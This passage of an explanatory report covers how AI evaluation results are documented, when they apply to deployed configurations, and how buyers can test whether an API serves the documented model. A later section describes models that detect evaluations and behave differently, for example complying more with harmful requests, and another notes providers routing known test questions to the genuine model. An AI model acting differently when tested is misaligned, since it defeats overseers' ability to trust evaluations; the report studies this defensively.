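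Single-source results from developers were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1 percent) and general benchmarks (12.5 percent), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8 percent). The agent figure matters to the broadband company because it is buying an agent. The safety figure looks surprisingly low given how many in-house safety tests developers describe in their system cards, but the project may not have collected many of those tests.

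### Missing from the document or from the database

All these percentages describe the project's database, where a blank field can mean that the tester never published the setting or that it was lost between the document and the database. For example, the HELM record for GPT-4o lists the harness version and inference platform as unknown. Its scores appear to come from a leaderboard's summary file, but HELM also publishes more detailed files that may contain the missing settings. The database's format can also hide settings. In designing the format, Batzner and colleagues moved fields that did not meet all their criteria to a section for additional details or left them out, so a program that reads only the standard fields would miss that information.

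The same problem affects the comparison between developers and outsiders. Because the 180 pairs cover the same models and benchmarks, differences between tests cannot explain the gap between 0.0 and 16.6 percent. But part of the gap may come from the format, because outsiders often use a harness whose log a converter can read automatically, while developers usually publish their scores on web pages and in PDFs. Developers also publish useful settings that the two basic fields don't cover, such as the reasoning effort behind GPT-5's headline scores. Still, the 0.0 percent means that a reader who relies on the database will find neither basic setting for the developers' results in these pairs.

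The median completeness of 10.7 percent, or 3 of 28 fields, is even weaker evidence about the original documents. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, so the median benchmark probably had none. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, those with a description scored 93 percent and the rest scored 11 percent. Many of the low-scoring benchmarks may have detailed papers that the tool has not yet processed. No benchmark can currently score more than about 93 percent, because the database has no entries for two of the 28 fields, the link to a plan registered before the test and the benchmark's maintenance status.

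Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection does not include every result and that the results they missed probably differ from those they collected. But they argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. The *Quickstart* goes further and treats every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". This is unfair to a tester who reported settings that a converter then dropped.

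The project's live dashboard, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, gives a lower figure than the paper, which is another reason for caution. The paper reports an undisclosed setting in 96.5 percent of 50,461 combinations, while the dashboard reports one in 78 percent of 134,652. Developers are unlikely to have gone back and added settings to that many old reports. More likely, the project added better-documented results or changed how it reads or counts the fields.

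Someone could settle much of this by drawing 100 flagged results at random and looking for the missing settings in the original documents and their appendices. If 20 of the 100 were complete, the estimated share of results with settings missing from the documents would fall from 96.5 to about 77 percent. Reuel and colleagues checked the name matching by hand but do not appear to have checked the blank fields that way.

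### What the basic fields leave out

The reproducibility signal could also be too lenient. It does not require a seed, the hardware or any other control on randomness. It does not require the exact prompt or the reasoning effort either, and both can change a score considerably. A result for "assist-latest" with a temperature and a token limit would pass, even though that name is an alias.

Adding these fields would probably produce many more flags. *ReproEvalCard* (2026) proposes a list of the minimum materials for repeating tests of systems built from several language-model steps. Its audit of 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 found that 75 percent gave no controls on randomness and 61 percent did not provide the intermediate steps. But some hosted reasoning models don't let customers set a temperature, so a blank in that field may be correct. A better form would let testers write "not adjustable"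 instead of leaving the field empty.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* warns that "reproducible in principle" does not mean that anyone has reproduced the result. Even a successful rerun would not reveal that the helpdesk harness scores leniently.

### What other audits found

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found model cards in 32,111 (43 percent) of 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 15.4 percent of the cards had an evaluation section, while 74.3 percent had a training section. Even among the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models, only 47 percent had an evaluation section.

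In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Three-quarters of the 500 had some safety information, but it often consisted of general warnings, with no test procedure that readers could repeat. More popular models did not have more detailed safety documentation.

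Programs that search for missing sections must handle very inconsistent headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and documents for five leading models and found 947 different section names. Evaluation information appeared under 52 of them, so a program that looks only for "Evaluation" would report many false gaps. More than 90 percent of the 100 cards included evaluation metrics, compared with 15.4 percent in the older study by Liang and colleagues. This may be partly because the cards were newer and partly because Mamirov and colleagues looked for the information itself, while Liang and colleagues searched for sections by keyword.

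Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models search the web and score the documentation of 50 models by majority vote. This cost less than $3 in total, so frequent checks are affordable. However, the three language models can make the same mistake. The scoring system also gives the model version only 2 of 100 points, so a developer could score 98 without saying which version its documents describe. A missing version should count for much more when a reviewer is tracing a test result.

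In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten model cards with 43 ethics requirements drawn mainly from published guidelines. The five cards that earlier studies had recommended covered 13 requirements between them, and the five for popular models covered 11. The cards gave only basic version numbers and modification dates, and none explained how the developer made the model auditable. All ten referred readers to other documents, which a reviewer has to read before calling a detail missing.

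Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, examined the logs behind agent tests instead of the published documents, to see whether someone could reconstruct an agent's decision from the log. A program runs twelve checks, including checks for the model version, tools, messages, scorer and errors. Each check scores 1 if the evidence is present, 0.5 if it is partial and 0 if it is missing, and the program averages the scores. Two public logs scored 0.458, a log from the Inspect harness scored 0.667 and an artificial example scored 0.833. None of the three real logs included an exact model version.

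The two logs with the same score had different faults. One did not identify who or what had scored the agent. The other did, but lacked a full record of messages and tool calls. Solozobov's program therefore lists the gaps as well, and withholds its top verdict if certain important evidence is incomplete, however high the average. Completeness scores for model cards would benefit from the same rule. The evidence is thin, though. It covers only four logs, and Solozobov chose the checks without testing them against other reviewers' judgments. Two of the twelve checks also give credit for information that does not come from the log. Without them, both public logs would score 0.35.

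These audits used different samples and definitions, so their percentages cannot be averaged or read as a trend. They generally found that a card or a score is much easier to find than the exact version and test procedure behind it. Their results also suggest that software could close many of the gaps. In the 2022 data, 639 cards had an environmental section, and a model-building tool had apparently written 542 of those sections automatically. A harness could add the snapshot, settings and seed to an evaluation report in the same way.

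### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can apply these checks in order. A program can do much of steps 2 to 5, but a person should confirm any gap before reporting it.

1. Write down the exact claim, including the score, metric, benchmark split and product name. Find the document in which the tester first published it.
2. Identify the snapshot and, for a product, the full configuration. If the document gives only an alias, look for the test date and ask which snapshot the alias pointed to.
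3. Follow every link. Check that it leads to a fixed version, that any hash matches, and that the target contains what the document attributes to it.
4. Look for the prompt, temperature, token limit, reasoning effort, seed, harness version and access route. For an agent, add the scaffold, tools and run limits. Search the appendices, code and logs before marking anything as missing, and keep "not found", "unknown to the tester" and "not applicable" separate.
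5. Recalculate the score from the individual answers, including failures and exclusions. Read a sample of the answers to check the scoring.
6. Find out who ran the test and who paid for it. If a second source gives the same score, check whether it ran its own test or copied the first.
7. Compare the score only with results that use the same split, metric and similar settings, and allow for the number of questions.
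8. Ask the tester for whatever is still missing. Set the number aside if nobody can identify what was tested or how it was scored. Otherwise, record the remaining gaps next to the score and compare the tested configuration with the one on sale.

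## Deciding whether a result applies to the deployed system

The tested configuration nearly always differs from the deployed one, because developers keep adjusting a model until they release it and suppliers keep changing products afterwards. A reviewer who rejected every result because of such differences would have almost nothing left to use. The reviewer therefore has to list the differences and decide, for each one, whether the result stands, whether someone has to justify still relying on it, or whether the tester has to repeat the test.

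By July the helpdesk assistant needs this kind of review. The account-security filter had cut its score to 815, so the supplier narrowed the filter to block fewer ordinary questions and made some smaller changes at the same time. The broadband company would now be buying a configuration called helpdesk-c47e15, but the brochure still gives the March result of 87 percent.

### Comparing two configurations

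A reviewer can work through the comparison in five steps:

1. Write down the claim that the result should support. "The assistant answers about 87 percent of customers' questions correctly" is a claim about the product as customers meet it. "The model cannot help someone break into an account" is a claim about a limit, and it may need a different test.
2. Put the two manifests side by side and mark each row as the same, different or unknown.
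3. Add the conditions that a manifest leaves out, such as how the harness sent the questions, how it scored refusals, and whether customers ask the same kinds of questions.
4. For each difference, work out whether it could change the answers that matter to the claim, and in which direction.
5. Decide, and write the reason next to the link between the old result and the new configuration.

A result still applies if the difference between the tested and deployed systems cannot affect the answers, or can only make the claim more likely to hold. It needs an argument that it still applies if the difference could plausibly affect the answers but a log, a small sample or a statement from the developer can put a limit on the effect. It needs a rerun if the difference affects many of the tested questions, or if nobody can estimate how many.

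| Difference | March test | Product in July | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage lookup | 2.3 | 2.4, which only changes the format of the tool's own log | Stands |
| System prompt | prompt 7 | prompt 8, which adds a closing offer of further help | Needs an argument, such as the results for a sample of 100 questions |
| Account-security filter | none | 1.1 | Needs a rerun |
| Developer's own filters | not disclosed | not disclosed | Needs a statement from the developer, or a rerun |
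| Form of the conversation | each question sent alone | customers ask follow-up questions | Stands for opening questions; follow-ups need a new test |

Several small changes can add up to a large one, so a row-by-row review may accept a result that no longer applies. Rerunning the test once on the product as sold covers all the changes together, including any that the developer has not disclosed. For a test as quick to run as the helpdesk's, this is less work than arguing about each row. If the test involved experts attacking a model for weeks, people will naturally prefer to argue about the rows than to repeat it.

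It matters whether the tested version was weaker or stronger than the deployed one, because developers use some results as lower limits and others as upper limits. A supplier that promises a score of at least 87 percent can rely on a test of a weaker version, since the product should do no worse. A developer that promises a limit on how much harm a model can do needs a test of a version at least as capable as the product.

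### Results from an earlier checkpoint

In December 2024 OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 with a system card in which o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on some tests. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an explanation from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. According to Roon, OpenAI had run the preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the released model.

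The product was better than the scores suggested, which was good for customers but a problem for a safety assessment. A checkpoint that follows instructions poorly may fail at dangerous tasks that the released model could complete, so its low scores don't set an upper limit on the released model's abilities. Roon added that OpenAI intends these evaluations more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to show off its abilities. That purpose makes the choice of a weaker checkpoint harder to defend.

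thezvi goes further and treats the card as largely about a different model. The posts support a narrower conclusion. They cover the preparedness tests and some of the benchmarks, and thezvi could not tell which version OpenAI had used in several other parts of the card.

OpenAI was much clearer eight weeks later, in its card for o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025). It reported using a near-final checkpoint for outside attacks on the model and for two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched checkpoint for everything else. The two shared a base model, and the launched one had "small incremental post training improvements". OpenAI judged that its risk recommendations remained valid.

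OpenAI openly argued that results from the near-final checkpoint apply to the launched one, and readers know exactly which results depend on that argument. The argument is weak, though, because OpenAI described the change as small without measuring its effect. On January 4 it had put the near-final checkpoint in a public contest, where attackers succeeded 3.6 percent of the time. OpenAI could have tried the successful attacks on the launched checkpoint and reported how many still worked, which would have taken far less effort than a second contest.

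The larger model in that family, o3, changed much more before its release. The nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests had tested a preview in December 2024, when it scored 76 percent with limited computing power and 88 percent with the limits lifted. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the testers measured 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences that could explain the gap:

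- The released o3 was a different model from the preview.
- It could also process images.
- It had less computing power available for each answer.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and had not trained the released model directly on it.
- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products.

At least four of these changes would each justify a rerun. The rerun measured their total effect but could not show how much each one contributed. Later readers could also easily confuse the two sets of results, because "low" referred to a computing budget in December and a reasoning setting in April. The December budget was unavailable in April.

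At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82 percent of those right. Counting the missing answers as failures would give a score of about 30 percent. ARC Prize kept the 82 percent score off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished early tended to be the easier ones.

### Variants that customers cannot get

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. In one sentence, its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised the model's ratio of performance to cost and reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The wording was accurate, but many readers must have thought the score belonged to the model they could download.

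LMArena objected within days, saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its policies. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in these comparisons, and that the downloadable version ranked 32nd. The rank may exaggerate the difference, because the score gaps between neighboring models are often small.

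No argument could have justified applying the experimental version's LMArena score to the ordinary version. Meta had tuned the experimental version for human preference, which is what LMArena measures, so there was every reason to expect the ordinary version to score lower. The same would apply if the helpdesk supplier wrote a special system prompt for the 1,000 questions and sold the assistant with a different one.

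Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million LMArena votes in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few large developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in one month before the Llama 4 release. They also found no guarantee that a version on the leaderboard matched the one in the developer's public API. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard and so has an interest in the outcome, and they disclose this.

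Private testing also raises scores through luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each measured score has a random error of the same typical size. The highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. Even if the developer released exactly the winning variant, with a perfect manifest, customers would find it worse than its score. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every submitted score permanently and limiting the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time.

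### Safeguards that send questions to another model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened each prompt for topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them. API customers got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how this affected outside testers.

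On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56 percent when each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures moved the model from second place to 94th. On the firm's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14 to 74.92, so a buyer who saw only that average would have missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

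Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5 alone. If both scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 must have supplied the 37.6-point difference, so the classifiers flagged at least 37.6 percent of the questions. They flagged at most 44.44 percent, because Fable 5 answered 55.56 percent correctly. Fable 5 therefore answered between 89 and 100 percent of the unflagged questions correctly. That range does not show how well it would have done on the flagged questions, which were on different subjects.

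These rates are far higher than customers should expect on average. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions. Both figures can be correct, because few people regularly ask graduate-level biology questions. Whether the result applies therefore depends on what customers ask as well as on what the supplier deploys. A law firm could reasonably ignore the lower GPQA score, but a biology laboratory using the API without the fallback should treat it as a warning.

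Testers could also credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers by accident, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer. The testers behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, separated the tasks with a switch from those without one. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, the pass rate was 17.6 percent where Opus 4.8 took over, and the combined rate was 22.0 percent. These rates imply that Opus 4.8 took over on about 15 percent of the tasks, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a refusal rate of about 35 percent. The testers may have counted takeovers and refusals differently.

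A report on a product like this should state how many questions the named model answered, how many a substitute answered and how many went unanswered, with separate scores for the named model's answers and the substitute's. Readers can then combine these figures to match the product being offered.

### Tests without safeguards

Many developers remove safeguards from a model before they test it for dangerous abilities, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They also need to know what could happen if an attacker got around a classifier, and how strong the classifier has to be. For o3-mini, OpenAI trained separate research versions that would not refuse unsafe requests, and aimed to test the "worst known case". To be cautious, its safety advisers then gave the launched model the same risk ratings as the research versions.

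Testing a model without safeguards removes one reason for underestimating the danger, but OpenAI still calls the results a lower bound because better prompts, more training or a better scaffold could bring out further abilities.

A result from a test without safeguards does not describe the deployed product. An ordinary user will get less help with dangerous requests than the score suggests, and may also have harmless requests refused, which such a test cannot detect. The broadband company needs to know how often customers with real problems will trigger the filter, so it has to test with the filter on.

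Developers now disclose much more about these choices than OpenAI did for o1, but the details differ:

| Release | Snapshot tested | Safeguards and settings | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Near-final checkpoint for all tests | No safeguards in tests of dangerous abilities | What changed before release |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Final deployed checkpoint unless stated; early snapshot for outside testers | No safeguards in tests of dangerous abilities; usually one agent | How safe the multi-agent mode is |
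| GPT-5.6 update for ChatGPT, August 2026 | August versions, which OpenAI distinguishes from July's | Disallowed-content tests without system-level safeguards; safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, ability tests at the highest | How safe the product is at high effort |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | One underlying model | Stricter safeguards for Fable, looser ones for Mythos | Which results hold for both |

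xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company used a near-final checkpoint but does not explain how the released one differs, which leaves readers with less information than they had for o3-mini. The card also shows how much a system prompt can matter. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers 47 percent of the time. When xAI added a short instruction to answer truthfully, the rate fell to 21 percent. With reasoning turned off, the instruction lowered the rate from 63 to 54 percent.

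The card is unclear about which rate applies to customers. One passage says that xAI implemented the honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast, but a later one says that the deployed system prompt contains no explicit instruction of this kind. The later passage is more specific and accompanies the results, so 47 percent is probably the better guide for the default product. A company that writes its own prompt should run the test again.

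xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is an improvement, since most results come from the final deployed checkpoint. However, customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, and xAI did most of its testing on the single agent. Where it tested both, the results were often close. The single agent complied with 1 percent of harmful requests that used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat the safeguards) in the user's message, and the multi-agent mode complied with 2 percent. The gap was larger on a measure of overconfidence, at 0.19 and 0.26. On AgentHarm, a test of malicious multi-step tasks, the single agent had a violation rate of 30 percent and xAI reported no multi-agent figure. A customer using several agents can't assume that the 30 percent carries over, because agents that divide up a task may each see only a harmless-looking part of it.

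Outside testers received an early snapshot of Grok 4.20, as they had for o3-mini. In both cases, the most independent evidence has the weakest connection to the released product. This is hard to avoid entirely, because outsiders need time to test before a release and developers use that time to make changes. It would help to give outside testers a few days with the final checkpoint to repeat their most important tests.

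OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports tests for disallowed content that leave out system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behavior is acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on sexual content, but OpenAI applies a further safeguard in ChatGPT to stop graphic material from reaching users. The published score therefore probably makes the product look worse than it is. OpenAI does not give a score with the safeguard on, so a reader cannot tell how large the difference is.

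OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, because most people use ChatGPT that way, and the ability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. As a result, a subscriber who moves the slider to high effort gets a configuration for which OpenAI has published ability scores but no matching safety scores. The product's name also isn't enough to identify the model, because after the update "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant the August model in ChatGPT and the July model in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

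Some of these decisions are easier for Anthropic's paired Fable and Mythos releases, because the paired models have the same weights. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

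Mythos's score on a test of hacking ability can serve as an upper limit for Fable's if the two use similar tools and settings. A test of how often Fable refuses hacking requests provides little information about Mythos. The result of an ordinary coding benchmark should apply to both if the tester checks the log and finds that the classifiers flagged no prompts.

### Comparing the two helpdesk runs

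The narrowed filter calls for a rerun, so the supplier sends the original 1,000 questions to helpdesk-c47e15 with the same harness and settings. The product answers 850 correctly, 20 fewer than in March. With both per-item files, the buyer can sort the questions by what happened in each run:

| | Right in July | Wrong in July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in March | 835 | 35 | 870 |
| Wrong in March | 15 | 115 | 130 |
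| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The score changed by (15 − 35)/1,000, or −2.0 percentage points. Only the 50 questions whose result changed contribute to this difference, and the other 950 cancel out. The standard error of the change is

√(35 + 15 − (35 − 15)²/1,000) / 1,000 = √49.6 / 1,000,

or about 0.70 points. The 95 percent interval is −2.0 ± 1.96 × 0.70, which runs from about −3.4 to −0.6 points. Zero lies outside it, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

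If the supplier had sent only the totals, the buyer would have to treat the runs as if they used separate sets of questions. The standard error would then be √(0.87 × 0.13/1,000 + 0.85 × 0.15/1,000), or about 1.55 points, and the interval would run from about −5.0 to +1.0. The buyer could not rule out a five-point loss or a slight improvement. With the per-item files, the interval is less than half as wide for the same number of questions.

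A real change may still be too small to matter. Suppose the buyer and supplier had agreed before the rerun to treat the two configurations as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 3 points. The usual method is to test separately, at the 5 percent level, whether the change is above −3 and whether it is below +3, which is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. Here the interval is −2.0 ± 1.645 × 0.70, or about −3.2 to −0.8. It extends slightly below −3, so the test does not show that the configurations are equivalent.

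The best estimate is still a fall of 2 points, but the evidence is too weak to exclude a fall of more than 3. If the supplier raised the margin to 3.5 points after seeing the result, the margin would no longer protect anyone. The supplier could instead run a larger test on new questions. If the true rates of change match those in the table, about 1,350 questions would give an even chance of passing, and about 3,100 would give an 80 percent chance.

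The buyer no longer needs the March score, because 850 is a direct measurement of the product on sale. Equivalence would be useful for tests that nobody has repeated, such as the outside laboratory's, which gave a score of 780. If the rerun had shown equivalence, the supplier could have used it as part of an argument that the laboratory's result still held. It did not, so the supplier should ask the laboratory to test at least a sample of the new answers.

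The buyer also reads the 35 questions that the assistant now gets wrong, 20 of which the filter blocked. The other 15 losses are equal in number to the gains, which is about what random variation would produce at a temperature of 0.7. The buyer might want the assistant to block some of the 20, such as a request to change an account's email address without a security check, but the harness marks those as wrong because the expected phrase is missing. Before the next test, the buyer and supplier should agree which questions the filter ought to block, then score them separately.

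### Models that behave differently in tests

A model can behave differently in a test than in deployment, even with an identical configuration, if it detects signs that it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (NeurIPS 2025) identified patterns of internal activity associated with test awareness in several open-weight models, then strengthened or weakened those patterns and measured what changed. It reports that reasoning models sometimes behave differently when they detect an evaluation. A model may try harder to pass, or it may comply more readily with a harmful request because real consequences seem unlikely. The test could therefore make the product look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

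A test can understate how often a model gives unsafe answers if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers in 5 percent of real conversations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 40 percent of the test conversations, the measured rate would be 0.6 × 5, or 3 percent. Using the same snapshot, prompt and filters as the deployed system would not correct this, and a rerun would give about 3 percent again.

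Testers usually look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning. xAI found it in 9 percent of its audit scenarios for Grok 4.20, and warned that the model might recognize other tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, expects the problem to affect every developer that trains models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. In one experiment cited as evidence, researchers removed all the examples that mentioned a test from one stage of training, but such mentions still became more common during the next stage, even though it was short. This is suggestive, but more frequent mentions of tests do not show how much the models' behavior changes.

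Developers can reduce the gap by making tests resemble ordinary use and by comparing the results with what happens after release. OpenAI draws some of its test conversations from difficult examples in real traffic. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the model with real users. It said it would investigate the discrepancy. One possible cause is the model's awareness of being tested. Another is that OpenAI designed the simulated users to be adversarial, which most real users are not.

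Test awareness is probably a minor worry for questions about bills and outages, but it matters more for conduct, such as whether the assistant reveals another customer's address to a persistent caller. The broadband company could ask for a trial month in which people grade a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed. The sample would also cover the follow-up questions that the 1,000-question test leaves out.

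## Testing whether a service runs the documented model

The broadband company's trial month would show how well the assistant answers real customers, but not which model is answering them. The supplier's manifest lists the snapshot assist-2026-03-12, but the live service could still send customers' questions to a different model.

A provider that departs from the documented model usually does so to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can cut its computing costs by replacing a large model with a smaller one or a compressed copy. It may also switch models temporarily when the advertised one is overloaded. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds less obvious savings, such as dropping the early part of a long conversation or giving the model less time to reason. Providers can also misconfigure a service without noticing.

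### False alarms and power

Suppose the buyer has a trusted copy of the claimed model, meaning the same weights running on a computer the buyer controls. For a prompt x, the trusted copy gives each answer y a probability P(y | x), and the service gives it Q(y | x). The buyer sees only samples of answers and must use them to decide whether P and Q are the same.

Comparing single answers doesn't work because outputs normally vary from run to run. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services with random sampling turned off, and the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

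The buyer therefore needs a rule for how large a difference must be to flag the service. The rule's false alarm rate is how often it flags a service that runs the documented model, and its power is how often it flags one that runs a different model.

Suppose the claimed model begins its answer to a certain question with "Yes" half the time, and a cheaper model does so 70 percent of the time. The buyer asks the service this question 100 times and flags the service if at least 60 answers begin with "Yes". The false alarm rate, which is the chance of flagging a service running the claimed model, is about 3 percent. The power, which is the chance of flagging a service running only the cheaper model, is about 99 percent.

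If the service uses the cheaper model for only one request in ten, its answers begin with "Yes" 52 percent of the time, and the test's power drops to about 7 percent. The buyer would need about 4,700 answers to raise the power to 80 percent at the same false alarm rate. Practical tests need fewer answers because they use much more of each one than the first word.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two piles of answers. Their test works as follows:

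1. Choose about 25 prompts. They used the openings of Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the trusted copy and ten from the service, with the same settings.
3. Take every pair of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Add the average count for pairs from the trusted copy to the average for pairs from the service, then subtract twice the average for mixed pairs.
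5. Shuffle the answers between the two piles many times and repeat the calculation. Flag the service if the real result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

If two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average and two answers from different sources agree at 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets of answers come from the same model, all three averages should be about 12 and the result should be close to zero.

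The test had a median power of 77.4 percent, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, against compressed and watermarked versions of five open-weight models. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (model services at particular addresses) that offered Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test could not show whether a provider had compressed the model, watermarked its answers or made a mistake in the settings. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

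### How a provider could avoid detection

Cai and colleagues studied providers that try to hide a substitution. When 20 percent of the answers came from a compressed copy of a large Llama model, the power of the equality test fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false alarm rate. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20 percent even when every answer came from a compressed copy.

Simpler checks did no better. A compressed model gives the same name as the original when asked what it is, and a system prompt can make it claim to be another company's model. Classifiers trained to tell compressed models' answers from the originals' were right about half the time, the same as guessing. MMLU scores also barely differed, with Llama-3-70B at 78.2 percent and its compressed copy at 77.8 percent.

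A provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The helpdesk supplier has had the same 1,000 questions since March, so it could easily do this. The buyer should keep some questions private.

Some APIs return token probabilities with the answer. These are a stronger signal because they change noticeably when the weights change, though a tester still has to allow for small differences between machines. Providers can withhold the probabilities, and in March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned none.

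### Ranking each answer among a hundred others

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) wanted a test that a provider could not distinguish from normal traffic. They sent the service 100 prompts from real conversations, each only once, and collected 100 answers to each prompt from the trusted copy of the model.

They then scored every answer by how unlikely its wording was under the trusted copy. At each position, that copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so less likely wording scores higher.

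If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 trusted answers, its percentile is 0.37. When both come from the same model, the percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute's answers may bunch near one end. The test sorts the n percentiles from r₁ to rₙ and measures how far they are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

A large ω² counts as evidence of a different model.

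Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100 percent. For models compressed to 4 bits per weight, their test's average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, depending on the model, and the equality test's was between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. A change this hard to detect can still matter to a buyer, because small changes in wording can affect a difficult task. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of Llama-3-8B scored 15 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 20 percent for the original.

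The rank test was also less sensitive to trivial formatting. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the equality test flagged it every time. After the researchers restored the space, the flag rate fell to 21 percent. But both tests assume that the tester knows which settings the service uses.

### Separating settings from substitution

Services often don't publish their settings. An honest provider may use a different temperature, add a short system prompt, or apply a penalty for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. It relies on the fact that a new setting usually shifts all the answers a little, while occasionally substituting another model leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few very unusual ones.

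The tester sends 200 prompts, collects one answer to each and runs the answers through the trusted copy. The test then has three steps.

**Scoring.** For each token, the program calculates how surprising it was to the claimed model (s), how much surprise the model would expect at that position on average (H), and the variance of that surprise (σ²). An answer's score is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ².

A typical answer scores near zero, and a score above 3 is rare.

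The program tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift caused by the provider's settings.

**Counting the unusual answers.** The program counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a limit. To set this limit, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model themselves in 16 to 19 plausible configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that honest audits exceed no more than 5 percent of the time, and they used the highest of these counts.

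In one setup, the limit was five answers scoring above 3. If a provider runs the right model at a higher temperature than expected, the second step finds that temperature and adjusts for it, leaving few answers above 3. If the provider takes 20 of the 200 answers from another model, and nine of those still score above 3 after the adjustment, the test flags the provider.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest endpoints, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. The false alarm rate was at most 0.069 on any of them. To measure power, they mixed real answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. With 10 percent substitution and 200 requests, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings:

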